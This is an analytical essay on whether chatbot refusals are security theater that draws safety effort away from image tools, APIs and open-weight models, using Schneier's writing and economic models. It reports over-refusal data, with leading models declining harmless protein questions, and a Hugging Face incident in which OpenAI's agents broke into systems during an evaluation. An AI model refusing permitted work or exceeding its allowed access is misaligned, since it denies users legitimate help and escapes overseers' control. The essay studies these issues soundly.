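# Chatbot Refusals and Less Visible Misuse: Where AI Safety Effort Goes

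## The claim that refusals draw effort from other misuse routes

The best-known measure AI companies take to stop people from doing harm with their products is the refusal, in which a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude openly declines a user's request. People complain that chatbots still answer some dangerous requests and turn down harmless ones (a false refusal). Some critics also argue that refusals take up safety effort that would do more good elsewhere, because much misuse of AI involves image generators, software that calls a model directly, and models that people download and run on their own machines.

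The complaint gets its force from the contrast between models that refuse many harmless questions and one that refuses almost nothing. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) put protein-design questions to 19 AI models. The harmless questions concerned human proteins with no biosecurity flag, such as a common target of cancer drugs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused these 76.6% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 57.9%. Llama 3.3, a Meta model that anyone can download, refused none. On 15 further questions, written so that any careful model should refuse them, Llama refused once in 75 attempts.

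So a chatbot may refuse to answer a biologist's ordinary question, while someone with worse intentions has other options. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* describes downloadable models that someone has modified to remove their tendency to refuse. They run on a home computer, where the developer cannot see what anyone asks. Image tools are another route to misuse. In the most notorious case, around the turn of 2026, users of xAI's Grok had it edit photographs of real people to undress them.

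An incident in July 2026 seemed to illustrate the contrast. Hugging Face, a platform that hosts downloadable models, found that autonomous AI agents had broken into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff first gave the attack logs to leading commercial models. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Staff then analyzed the logs with GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, on their own computers. The company noted that no usage policy had bound the attacker, but said this was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

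The story is a good example of a false refusal, but not of a criminal using an unguarded route. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that the intruders were OpenAI's own agents, acting during a cybersecurity evaluation.

### Where safeguards sit

A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent or limit misuse, and refusals are only one kind. Companies can act while training a model, while it answers, after monitoring an account, and when deciding who gets access to the model.

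Refusals come mostly from training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the main method is to have people rate a model's answers and train it towards those they rated well. Developers also write prompts designed to trick the model into helping, and train it to decline them. In its published rules for model behaviour, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to follow instructions except in certain categories, which require either a refusal or a "safe completion", an answer that helps only as far as is safe. A model trained to decline still has the knowledge, so a developer can also try to leave it unable to answer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, lists this suppression of capabilities next to refusal training.

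A filter is a separate program that screens requests or answers and blocks some of them. To the user, a filter's block and a model's refusal can look identical. When Weidener and colleagues ran their 15 dangerous questions, every refusal from Anthropic's models was returned as a content filter block. In the main test, 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals cited safety policy, which the researchers took as a sign of a filter with stock wording. They therefore attribute the result to Anthropic's whole service and decline to say how much of it is due to the model. Commentators are often less careful about this distinction. *The safety penalty*, by the security vendor Cisco Talos, says "the model" refused Hugging Face's request, but Hugging Face wrote only that the providers' guardrails had blocked it.

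In account enforcement, the provider reviews what an account has done over days or weeks and may suspend it. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why this is easier than judging requests one at a time. The text of a phishing email is ordinary, and the malicious part is the web page it links to, which the model has no access to. A model could therefore refuse all phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. An analyst who can review hundreds of requests from one account has far more evidence.

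A case study on Korean-language malware in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, a series of threat reports, shows the same thing from the provider's side. The account holders had asked for help with browser extensions and cryptocurrency wallets, and for a sample privacy policy for Apple's App Store. Many honest programmers make the same requests. OpenAI linked the requests to a single operation, disabled the accounts and shared identifying details with its partners.

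Before any of this, a company decides how to release its model. It can keep the model to itself, offer it through its own app, let customers' software call it, or publish its weights, the numbers that make the model work. Publishing the weights can't be undone, because even if hosting sites delete their copies, nobody can recall the ones people have already saved. It also removes most of the other safeguards, since filters and account enforcement run on the provider's computers. A downloaded model keeps only the safeguards the developer built into it, and whoever downloads it can alter those too.

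### Four channels, and who can see into them

A misuse channel is a route by which someone gets harmful help or content from an AI system. Four of them matter most.

- A chatbot is an app or website where a person converses with a model.
- An image tool makes or edits pictures or video on request, on the provider's computers.
- An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's own software send requests to a model that runs on the provider's computers.
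- An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and alter.

The categories overlap because "image" describes a kind of content and "API" a kind of access. The same model is often available through both a chatbot and an API. Many image models are open-weight, and an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) names altered versions of them as the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. One researcher could count that harm under images and another under open weights. Misusers also mix channels. OpenAI's February 2026 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, notes that they may use different models at different stages of a job.

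People who say that refusals are "visible" and other misuse is "hidden" rarely add to whom. The answer changes from channel to channel.

| Channel | Ordinary user | Misuser | Provider or developer | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Sees each refusal | Sees each refusal, and can rephrase or leave | Can read the conversation | Sees the refusals that users post; hears of misuse mainly through reports |
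| Image tool | Sees blocked requests | Sees the finished picture | Can inspect requests and pictures | May see nothing until the pictures spread |
| API | Sees the customer's product, often without knowing which model is behind it | Sees every answer and every block | Can read the requests | Sees nothing unless someone reports it |
| Open weights | Sees refusals, if the model still makes any | Sees everything, and can remove the refusals | Sees nothing | Sees nothing unless the results surface |

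A provider can see much of what its users do. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used ChatGPT to run fake personas on social media. The people behind them also had ChatGPT write and polish their internal work reports, which laid out their precautions against discovery, and OpenAI could read all of this. The public knows about these accounts because OpenAI chose to report them, and OpenAI also chose which cases to include.

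Outsiders can measure a model's refusals very well by opening an API account and sending test questions, which is how Weidener and colleagues reached all 19 of their models. But they can't see other customers' requests, so even a careful tester may end up with no figures on what customers do with the model, including any misuse.

Image tools also affect the person in the picture. That person made no request and saw no refusal, and may learn of the image only after the harm has happened, when someone else shows it to them.

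Misuse is hardest to see when people run open-weight models on private machines, where there is no account and no log. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, points out that some people instead use these models through a company that runs them in the cloud and can monitor their use. The safeguards on open-weight models are also hard to assess. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reviewed developers' documentation and found little on most kinds of technical safeguard, for image and video models as well as for text. Some of those developers may have done more than they documented, but outsiders have no way to check.

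### Four premises

The claim that refusals pull effort away from other misuse needs four things to be true:

1. Refusals are easier for outsiders to see than other safeguards are.
2. Refusals prevent little harm.
3. Much harm runs through channels other than the chatbot.
4. Effort on refusals reduces effort on other safeguards.

Critics who call refusals security theater, meaning measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer, are asserting the first two points. News stories about fake nudes or altered models mostly bear on the third. Neither establishes the fourth, which is needed to say that refusals "draw" effort from other misuse routes.

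The second and third premises can also conflict. If most would-be misusers now use downloaded models, the reason could be that chatbots were never much use to them. It could equally be that chatbots refused to help them, in which case the refusals had an effect, even if they only moved the misuse elsewhere. This switch from a guarded channel to a less guarded one is called substitution. Where it happens, a large number of incidents on unguarded channels is weak evidence that refusals are useless, and may even be evidence that they work.

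The fourth premise can be false even if the first three are true. An imaginary company might have sixty people working on refusals and ten on account enforcement, when one more person on enforcement would prevent more harm than one more on refusals. That is misallocation, but whether the refusal work causes the shortage on enforcement depends on what would happen if the company cut the refusal team to forty. If the twenty people moved to making the model better at writing code, enforcement would still have ten people, so the refusal work would not be the cause of the shortage.

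Crowding out occurs when more effort on one safeguard causes less effort on another. It differs from misallocation, which means that the next hour of work would prevent more harm if it went to other safeguards against misuse instead of refusals. If management has fixed the safety budget at 70 people, each person added to refusals leaves one fewer for the other safeguards. If the two teams draw on separate budgets, more work on refusals doesn't reduce other work. It might even increase it, for instance if the refusal team builds a list of dangerous requests that the enforcement team can then search for. Crowding out can also occur without misallocation, if refusals were the better use of the people.

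Arguments about wasted safety effort tend to assume a fixed budget without saying so. *Guardrails Under Test* does this in a related dispute over whether worry about AI escaping human control takes effort away from work on terrorism and fraud. It argues that each hour spent on the hypothetical danger is taken from work on a harm that is already killing people. That follows if both hours come from the same budget, but often they don't, or nobody has checked whether they do.

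The fourth premise could also be true without a shared budget. Managers have limited attention, and a company that is praised or blamed for its refusals may look at little else. Complacency could also draw effort away from other work. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) warns that once refusals are in place, it is easy to rely on the idea that the model will no longer produce the harmful output. In that case, refusals could do damage even if they took few resources, because they would make other work look unnecessary.

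The channels also often belong to different companies. Hours that Anthropic spends on Claude's refusals can't come out of the safety budget of a firm in another country that publishes image models. For refusals at one company to weaken safeguards at another, the two must share something that carries the effect, such as regulators' attention or research funding. The fourth premise therefore contains at least two claims, one about what happens inside a company and one about what happens between companies, and evidence for one does little to support the other. Cutting back on refusals would free up resources where they crowd out other work, but elsewhere a company could drop every refusal and leave its image tools and APIs as exposed as before.

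## Whether refusals are security theater

The security technologist Bruce Schneier coined the phrase "security theater" in 2003 and used it mostly to criticize measures that the United States adopted after the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001. His essay *Beyond Security Theater* (2009) defined it as measures that make people feel safe "without doing anything to actually improve their security". One example was the uniformed guard who looks at photo IDs in an office lobby. The guard looks like security, but nobody had ever explained how knowing that a visitor owns a photo ID protects the building. Another example was the National Guard troops who stood in American airports after the attacks with no bullets in their guns.

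The definition relies on the difference between feeling secure and being secure. Actual security depends on how likely an attack is and how well the countermeasures work, but people can feel safer or less safe than they are. Frightened people want their leaders to do something, and leaders tend to choose measures people can see. Schneier thought the best defenses against terrorism were investigation, intelligence and emergency response, which he called "largely invisible." British police used ordinary detective work to catch the men who planned to blow up airliners with liquid explosives, and would have caught them whatever target or explosive they had chosen. Confiscating liquids at airports helps only if the next attackers also use liquids.

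Schneier's examples about terrorism don't show that visible security measures are useless in general, since a bank vault is highly visible and works well. His argument still appeals to critics of AI companies, who can compare refusals to the liquids ban and the analyst who reads through a suspicious account's history to the detective.

### When theater helps

Schneier had also defended some theater. In a 2007 essay, *In Praise of Security Theater*, he described visiting friends in a maternity ward where newborns wore ankle bracelets that set off an alarm if someone carried them out. Kidnappers had taken about 233 infants nationwide over the previous 22 years, or one for every 375,000 births, while one infant in 145 died of other causes. The bracelets could prevent very little harm, but they were cheap and let parents relax when a doctor took the baby away for tests. When people's fear exceeds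 the risk, a measure that only reassures them can bring their fear closer to the actual risk. Schneier thought the airport troops were no use as guards, but that putting them there to calm travelers was "probably the right thing to do".

Schneier still thought security theater was usually a bad trade, because it takes money and time and restricts freedom, and because politicians and companies use it to avoid the hard work of real security. *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater* (Glaskowsky, 2008) reports a further problem that an audience member raised at one of his talks. If the real danger grows, people still feel reassured by the theater and underestimate the threat. This matters for AI because models improve quickly. Someone who decided in 2023 that refusals were enough to handle dangerous requests may still believe it several model generations later.

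### A test for theater

Schneier's account suggests three conditions for calling a safeguard wasteful theater:

- It makes some people feel safer.
- It reduces harm little or not at all.
- It costs something that would do more good elsewhere.

A measure that reassures without protecting is theater, but it's only worth objecting to if it's also expensive or harmful. Schneier considered the baby bracelets theater and was happy to keep them. False confidence is harmful if it stops people from asking for better protection.

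The test leaves out motive. In 2007 Schneier described security theater as "primarily designed" to make people feel secure, but in 2009 he defined it only by what the measure does. The later definition is easier to apply to AI companies, because outsiders rarely know why a company added a safeguard, and sincere engineers can build a useless one.

Some measures that look like theater, such as weak but real defenses, are not. A reader of Schneier's 2007 essay objected that the bracelet, unlike most theater, would work if someone tried to steal a baby. Whether a defense that rarely matters is worth having depends on its cost and on how bad the harm it prevents would be, so "little" in the test has to mean little protection relative to its cost.

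Visible security measures can also work by deterrence. A soldier with an unloaded gun may put off an attacker who doesn't know it's unloaded. A commenter on the 2009 essay argued that airport shoe screening won't stop a terrorist who can invent a new method, but may stop less imaginative ones who would copy an old method. A chatbot's refusal could similarly stop someone who asks for something nasty on impulse and gives up at the first obstacle. Critics who point out that a determined person can get around a refusal are usually thinking of the inventive attacker.

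Security measures can also protect the institution that adopts them. In *Why Smart Cops Do Dumb Things* (2007), Schneier argued that much counterterrorism spending is "Cover Your Ass" security, which protects officials from criticism after the next attack. Police in Boston had just shut down parts of the city over blinking advertisements for a cartoon, at a cost of more than $1 million. He argued that nobody would blame the police for missing a bomb in a backpack, but people would demand resignations if they missed one that looked like a bomb in a film. The bracelets protect hospitals in a similar way, by helping them in court if a kidnapper does take a baby.

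An AI company has a reason to stop its chatbot from writing a racist joke, because the user may post a screenshot. The refusal protects the company. It becomes security theater only if the company presents it as protection for everyone else and people believe that.

### The 2022 argument over "safety theater"

In 2022, a writer with some background in public relations applied the idea of security theater to AI in a post on a forum popular with people who worry about AI catastrophes. The writer criticized "public-facing censorship", meaning the refusal to give users something the model could plainly produce. Most of the examples came from image generators, so the argument concerned filters at least as much as a chatbot's own refusals.

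The writer of the post first questioned why companies filter their models. In the writer's example, a company announces a new model and blocks some of its outputs, but gives away enough detail for others to copy the model within months. The company has effectively released the harmful capability, but whoever publishes the unfiltered copy takes the blame. The writer argued that a company would not release the model at all if it thought the capability was truly dangerous, and concluded that the filters mainly protected the company from liability. That may well be right, but a delay of a few months can still be useful, and a company can worry about both lawsuits and victims.

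The writer then made three objections to the filters. The broadest was that censorship is bad, and that people looking back usually disagree with past censors. The writer mentioned the Hays Code, which restricted what Hollywood films could show, and a Chinese image model that rejected any prompt containing the word "democracy". A commenter replied that none of this explained what was wrong with stopping a model from producing slurs or threats. Users had recently tricked a bot built on OpenAI's GPT-3 into making violent threats, and the commenter thought this was a good reason for some restrictions.

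The writer answered that filters can't measure violence or hatefulness directly and must rely on proxies. On TikTok, people responded to the filters by replacing sensitive words with similar-sounding ones, and videos about sex education and war became harder to find. The commenter accepted this for human speech but thought wrongly blocking a machine's output did much less damage. The writer agreed that the argument wasn't especially strong.

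The next objection was the closest to Schneier. It held that hiding a model's bad outputs doesn't change the model, so people get an illusion of safety, and serious faults may go unrepaired because nobody sees them. The same commenter thought this would be the most convincing argument if it were true, but doubted that anyone was fooled. The commenter doubted, for example, that anyone believed the image generator Stable Diffusion was safe and would change their mind on seeing it draw something violent. In the commenter's view, people who liked these models already knew that others could misuse them, and would see a filter as a superficial fix.

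The last objection was that if companies call their content rules "AI safety", people who resent the rules will dismiss the whole field, including the people trying to prevent a catastrophe. The evidence for this was a few tweets. One commenter strongly agreed, saying that many conservatives and libertarians already saw AI safety as partisan censorship. The writer thought the left was just as annoyed, for instance over blocked material on sex education. The skeptical commenter replied that the quarrel between AI safety and AI ethics was much older than these filters, and that a few tweets would hardly change it.

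The objections about illusion and reputation are in tension, because filters create an illusion of safety only among people who trust them and damage the field's reputation only among people who don't. Both could happen, but the writer also said that the vast majority of people don't view censorship as safety. If so, the filters are unpopular, but they don't meet the first condition for theater with most of their audience, whether or not they work.

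### Whether refusals reassure anyone

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people put questions to chatbots and rate the replies, which ranged from a flat refusal to a full answer. The researchers gave each person a motive for each question. Someone asking for classic jokes, for example, might be compiling a coffee-table book or looking for material to turn against a group of people. Participants preferred full answers even when their assigned motive was malicious. Their next choice was a vague, general answer that never openly refused, which cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

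Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested whether refusals make a system seem careful. Each of the 599 participants judged 18 responses from an AI system that refused often, occasionally or never. Participants rated the answers from systems that refused as no more accurate than those from a system that always answered, although they should have trusted those answers more if they read refusals as caution. They were also less satisfied with refusals than with false answers, even though they recognized that the false answers were less accurate.

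People who receive refusals mostly seem to dislike them, which fits the commenter's view. But Nahar and colleagues studied a system that declined because it lacked good information, not because the request was dangerous, and thinking an answer is accurate is different from feeling safe. Both experiments also included only users. If a weapons refusal reassures anyone, it is more likely to be a legislator, journalist or parent who hears that the chatbot refused.

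### Red-teaming as reassurance for regulators

A better-documented case of reassurance involves red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. President Biden's 2023 order on AI mentioned it eight times. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises, most run by AI companies, and 104 research papers. It found no agreement on what red-teaming was for, who should do it or what the testers should report. Some paid testers, who had 30 to 50 minutes per task, kept returning to whatever harmful output was easiest to get. All six exercises turned up problems, but none led a company to withhold the model. Only half of the published accounts gave specific examples of the testers' findings.

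The paper objected to using red-teaming as "a catch-all response to quiet all regulatory concerns about model safety", which it said "verges on security theater". It didn't call red-teaming itself theater. Every exercise had revealed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to miss. But a useful test can become theater if officials believe it covers much more than it does.

Feffer and colleagues also sorted the papers by type of risk. They called a risk "dissentive" if people disagree about whether the output is harmful, as with hate speech or bomb instructions, and "consentive" if nobody thinks a properly working model should produce the output, as with leaked private data. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with dissentive risks and 19 only with consentive ones. Feffer and colleagues concluded that the focus on disputed outputs takes attention away from the undisputed ones. The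 count can't establish this, because it doesn't show what researchers would have written otherwise.

Those findings describe the field in early 2024. *Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) extended the criticism to the training that teaches models to refuse. It argued that this training and red-teaming had together made companies' safety claims acceptable to policymakers but could not guarantee safety. By the time it appeared, President Trump had rescinded Biden's order, the most prominent official endorsement of red-teaming.

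Practice has changed more slowly. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, found that testers still concentrated on flaws in single models and overlooked the wider systems of users and software around them. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a proposal for public red-teaming, noted broad support for large-scale testing by outsiders but few attempts to carry it out. A review from early 2026, *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, repeats the finding that most efforts focus narrowly on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model past its safeguards. Jailbreak tests measure how well refusals hold up but show little about what an API customer is doing across a thousand ordinary-looking requests.

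### Is it negligent to leave out theater?

Some people who accept that refusals are theater conclude that a company may as well leave them out. This came up over Grok 4, which xAI released on July 9, 2025. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) covered the missing documentation for Fortune. Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* reported that Samuel Marks, a researcher at the rival company Anthropic, acknowledged problems with Google's and OpenAI's safety evaluations but said that both companies at least tested their models and documented the findings. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that it was false to say the company had done no tests for dangerous capabilities. An anonymous forum user who had tried the model concluded that it had no meaningful safeguards.

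In the forum discussion, one commenter argued that this hardly mattered, because the risk that AI might kill everyone depends on how capable the systems are, and teaching them not to say ugly things is a matter of brand safety. Another thought xAI must be careless about safety in general if its model would give out a nerve gas formula. The first replied that leaving out a measure doesn't show negligence if the measure has no effect on the risk in question, or might even increase it.

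That reply is sound, but it doesn't help xAI much, because xAI never said its safeguards were pointless. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), published in August, described safeguards for refusing requests that would make it easier to develop chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapons. In a later risk framework, xAI (2025) acknowledged that advanced models without any safeguards could lower the barrier to such weapons. A third commenter drew the obvious conclusion that if the safeguards didn't work, xAI had failed at something it was trying to do. If xAI had openly called misuse safeguards for current models theater, leaving them out would at least have been a considered choice.

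There is also some evidence that better safeguards were available. Microsoft's *Grok 4* page, written for customers of its cloud service, reports that in the company's own evaluations, Grok 4 had a higher risk of producing harmful content than other models Microsoft offered directly, and scored lower on safety and jailbreak tests. The other models' better scores don't prove that those models prevented more harm in the world.

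The commenters also disagreed about smaller harms. One worried that a person in crisis could easily get self-harm instructions from Grok, and thought that even imperfect safeguards would add some friction. The skeptic thought a straightforward answer was slightly better and saw no sign that the instructions would seriously harm anyone. Nobody in the exchange had data on people in crisis. The newsletter ailabwatch took a middle position in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, calling xAI's plan against misuse disappointing but much less important than its weak plan for catastrophic risks. To be released, an xAI model had to meet several conditions, one of which was being dishonest less than half the time on a particular test.

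xAI went on adding safeguards. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from November, lists filters for requests about bioweapons, chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material. In April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) described training the model to refuse requests with a clear intent to break the law, without refusing merely controversial ones, and testing whether the refusals survive deliberate attempts to defeat them.

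### Three refusals

Whether a refusal is security theater depends on the request. Suppose a user asks for a cruel joke about a colleague. Refusing prevents very little harm, because the user could easily write one, but it's also hard to name anyone who feels safer because of the refusal. It probably mostly benefits the company, which avoids an embarrassing screenshot. The refusal becomes theater if the company offers it as proof that its product is safe.

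Requests for help with weapons are harder to judge because much depends on uplift, meaning how much the model adds to a person's ability to do harm beyond what other sources provide. Feffer and colleagues note that researchers routinely test models by asking how to build a bomb, even though related information is on Wikipedia. A model that answers has a brittle safeguard, but the answer may not make anyone more dangerous. With a nerve agent or a pathogen, however, expert help may be what an attacker lacks. The size of the harm matters too. If refusals stopped only one in a hundred serious attempts at a weapon that could kill thousands, they would be a weak defense but still worth having. These refusals are also the ones most likely to reassure legislators and the public, so if they don't work, the false confidence could be dangerous.

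A request for sexual images of children differs from both because the picture is itself the harm. Uplift is hardly relevant, since nobody has to build anything afterwards. If the refusal holds, the tool doesn't make the picture. The person may switch to a downloaded image model, and how often that happens has to be measured. But even if everyone switched, the company would have good reason not to make the picture itself, and doing so would be a crime in many countries. The refusal is therefore not theater, even if it doesn't reduce the total number of pictures.

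People can therefore settle part of the dispute over theater by definition, by deciding whether a company's motive matters, whose feelings count, and whether protecting the company counts as protection. They can also agree that an abusive image is harmful in itself. But applying the three conditions to a particular refusal requires evidence about who feels safer, how much harm the refusal prevents, and what the company would otherwise do with the money and staff. For weapons refusals, the last two matter most, and neither Schneier's examples nor the forum arguments include figures for them.

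## Why visible protection gets too much of the budget

A safeguard can do some good and still get more money than it should. Economists and political scientists have explained how this happens even when everyone involved is sensible and honest. Their explanation starts with the fact that managers can measure some parts of a job but not others.

### Rewarding what the boss can measure

Around 1990, Americans were arguing over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters thought teachers would work harder, while opponents thought they would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents an economic model of when the opponents would be right.

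The worker in their model has several tasks and limited attention, so time spent on one task leaves less for the others. The employer can pay a bonus only for what it can measure. A bonus on the measured task increases the worker's total effort, but it also shifts effort away from tasks that earn no bonus.

The effect is strongest when the worker cares how many hours they work in total but not which task they spend them on. Such a worker splits the day between two tasks only if an extra hour on either one pays the same. An extra hour on the unmeasured task pays nothing, so even a small bonus on the measured task leads the worker to spend every hour on it.

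Holmstrom and Milgrom illustrate this with a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can check whether the builder finishes on time, but has no good measure of courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. If a job done with no care is worthless, a bonus for finishing on time would ruin the job, because the builder would rush and stop taking care. The homeowner does better to pay a flat fee, even though finishing on time is valuable and easy to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, and a builder on a flat fee is willing to divide that work as the homeowner asks.

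More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the less an employer should reward the tasks that compete with it. The result depends on that competition, because if doing one task makes the other easier, a bonus on the measured task brings more of both.

The employer can also divide the work differently. In the model, it is best to give the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the rest to someone else, so that the bonus can't draw anyone away from the unmeasured work. A company with separate teams for refusals and account enforcement has already done something like this. But a manager still decides how many people each team gets, and if outsiders praise or blame that manager mainly for refusals, the manager has the same incentive as the builder to neglect the less visible work.

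### The voter and the government

*Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) applies similar reasoning to terrorism. In its model, a government divides a fixed budget among three uses. It can buy defenses that voters can see, each of which guards against a single tactic, such as passenger screening against hijacking. It can pay for general work that voters can't see, such as intelligence, which weakens the terrorists whatever they are planning. Or it can divert the money to its own purposes, which economists call rent-seeking.

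The terrorists respond to the defenses by choosing the tactic that is still most effective. The harm they do is therefore:

total harm = effectiveness of the best remaining tactic × the attackers' resources

Schneier contrasts visible defenses such as confiscating liquids, which make one tactic less effective, with general measures such as ordinary detective work, which reduce the attackers' resources.

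A voter could leave the whole spending decision to a government that wanted the same thing, but not to one that wants to divert more money than the voter would like. The voter can see the screening at the airport, but can't tell whether the government really spent the rest on secret intelligence work, as it says it did. The voter can still make re-election depend on the visible defenses, which gives the government a reason to spend more on them.

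A hypothetical example shows why a sensible voter would demand too much observable defense. Suppose a government with ten units of money would, if left alone, spend three on observable defenses and three on general work, and divert the other four. Suppose also that an even split is the best use of the six units spent on protection. If the voter insists on five units of observable defenses, the government has to find two more, and it takes one from general work and one from the diverted money. The split is now five to two, which is worse than an even one, but protection gets seven units instead of six. The voter is safer as long as the extra unit does more good than the worse split does harm. This may be the best option for a voter who sees only the observable defenses, though a voter who could see all the spending would never choose it.

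Spending more on observable defenses crowds out the government's general work. The formula for total harm suggests one reason the government would cut this work beyond the money already diverted from it. Once the terrorists' best tactic is less effective, taking away some of their resources prevents less harm than before.

Bueno de Mesquita found that the overspending is worse when the government cares more about diverting money, or less about terrorism, than voters do. It's also worse when terrorists have many tactics to choose from, since each observable defense covers only one. Voters can reduce the problem by making re-election more valuable to the government, for example by demanding less of it in areas other than security. The government will then give up more of the diverted money to stay in office.

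Bueno de Mesquita acknowledges a limitation that matters for AI. The model assumes that every defense voters can see guards against only one tactic and that every general defense is hidden. Real measures don't always fit this pattern; a plainclothes air marshal, for example, is hard to spot but guards only against hijacking. The model shows that governments overspend on measures that are both visible and narrow, but it can't show what would happen with measures that are only one of these.

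Researchers disagree about whether real voters skew spending like this. *Democracy, visibility and public good provision* (Mani and Mukand, 2007) argues that a "visibility effect" helps explain why governments neglect essential public goods. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that voters reward the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, although it estimates that a dollar of preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* reports the opposite and suggests that politicians have misjudged voters.

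The disaster research is only loosely related to the model. Relief comes after the damage, so it isn't a visible defense, and Healy and Malhotra describe shortsighted voters, while Bueno de Mesquita assumes a rational one. Research on terrorism is closer. Aksoy's *Electoral and partisan cycles in counterterrorism* shows that elections and a government's ideology both affect how much democratic governments do against domestic terrorism. But that finding is about the amount of activity, and the model's main prediction is about the split between what voters see and what they don't.

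### An illustration with three misuse channels

The same arithmetic applies to an AI company, shown here with invented figures. Each attempt at misuse does 10 units of harm through a chatbot, 8 through an image tool and 6 through an open-weight model. Misusers make 100 attempts and always pick the most harmful channel. The company has six units of effort. Each unit of effort lowers the harm per attempt by 1 on either the chatbot or the image tool. The company can't affect the open-weight model because people have already downloaded it.

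The company can also spend its effort on general, unseen work that prevents some of the attempts. The table shows two versions because the answer depends on how well this work succeeds.

| Where the six units go | Harm per attempt on the worst channel left | Attempts | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 10 (chatbot) | 100 | 1,000 |
| All on the chatbot | 8 (image tool) | 100 | 800 |
| Four on the chatbot, two on the image tool | 6 (all three equal) | 100 | 600 |
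| All on general work, removing 8 attempts per unit | 10 (chatbot) | 52 | 520 |
| All on general work, removing 5 attempts per unit | 10 (chatbot) | 70 | 700 |

If the company puts all six units of effort into the chatbot, only the first two reduce harm. They bring the chatbot down to 8, level with the image tool. After that, misusers move to the image tool, so the other four units achieve nothing. The chatbot safeguards therefore prevent 200 units of harm but waste two-thirds of the effort. Whether they appear to work depends on whether someone looks at all six units or only the last four.

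Moving two units to the image tool reduces the harm to 600 and makes all three channels equally harmful. After that, only general work can reduce the harm further, because a seventh unit on the chatbot or the image tool would still leave misusers able to do 6 units of harm with a downloaded model.

General work is better than the balanced split if each unit removes eight attempts, and worse if each removes five. Between those values, a mixture can be best. If each unit removed seven attempts, the company could put two units into the chatbot and four into general work, which would leave 72 attempts at 8 each, or 576, slightly better than the 580 from general work alone. In this example, the clear mistake is concentrating on one channel. Spending on visible safeguards can still make sense if it is spread over both channels and the hidden work isn't very effective.

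Real general work can also backfire. In April 1986, the United States bombed Libya to punish a state sponsor of terrorism. Attacks on American and British interests jumped in the next three months and took about a year to return to their earlier average (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023, *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*). If an AI company's hidden work backfired in a similar way, the number of attempts removed would be negative, and outsiders would find it hard to notice.

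### Whether people switch when a route closes

The illustration assumes that every misuser switches to the worst channel left. The best-known evidence for this kind of substitution comes from airports, which began installing metal detectors in January 1973. Over the next three years, hijackings fell steeply, while kidnappings and other hostage-taking rose.

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, tested this with quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988. They found that metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased other hostage attacks and assassinations. Stronger embassy defenses led to fewer sieges but more assassinations in the long run. Metal detectors also had a beneficial side effect, reducing incidents involving diplomats.

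The switch may even have made things worse for victims, since Bandyopadhyay and Sandler note that kidnappings in the 1970s caused more casualties than hijackings. According to Bocchino's university news article *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, Enders found that other attacks replaced hijackings one for one, so the detectors changed the number of hijackings but not the number of terrorist incidents. Enders concluded that governments do better to go after terrorists' money, weapons and recruits than to guard particular targets.

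The pooled figures offer limited support for that account. CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates crime-prevention measures, summarizes a 2006 review of five studies of airport security. Tighter security was associated with about 6 fewer hijackings per unit of time and about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds. The combined effect was not statistically significant, but that doesn't prove that the total number of attacks stayed the same. Four of the five studies also used data from the same period, 1968 to 1988, so they aren't fully independent.

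Hijackers also found ways past the detectors. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler describe a rise in hijackings between 1978 and 1981, after hijackers began using plastic guns or threatening passengers with bottles of supposedly flammable liquid. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is a jailbreak, which lets a misuser get past the refusals without switching to another channel.

Criminologists, who call substitution "displacement", have found much less of it in ordinary crime. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit, such as better locks or lighting. The evaluations included more than 570 checks for displacement, and 26% of the checks found it. In another 27%, crime also fell somewhere the measure didn't cover. In 13 studies that allowed a comparison, less crime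 moved to other places, on average, than was prevented.

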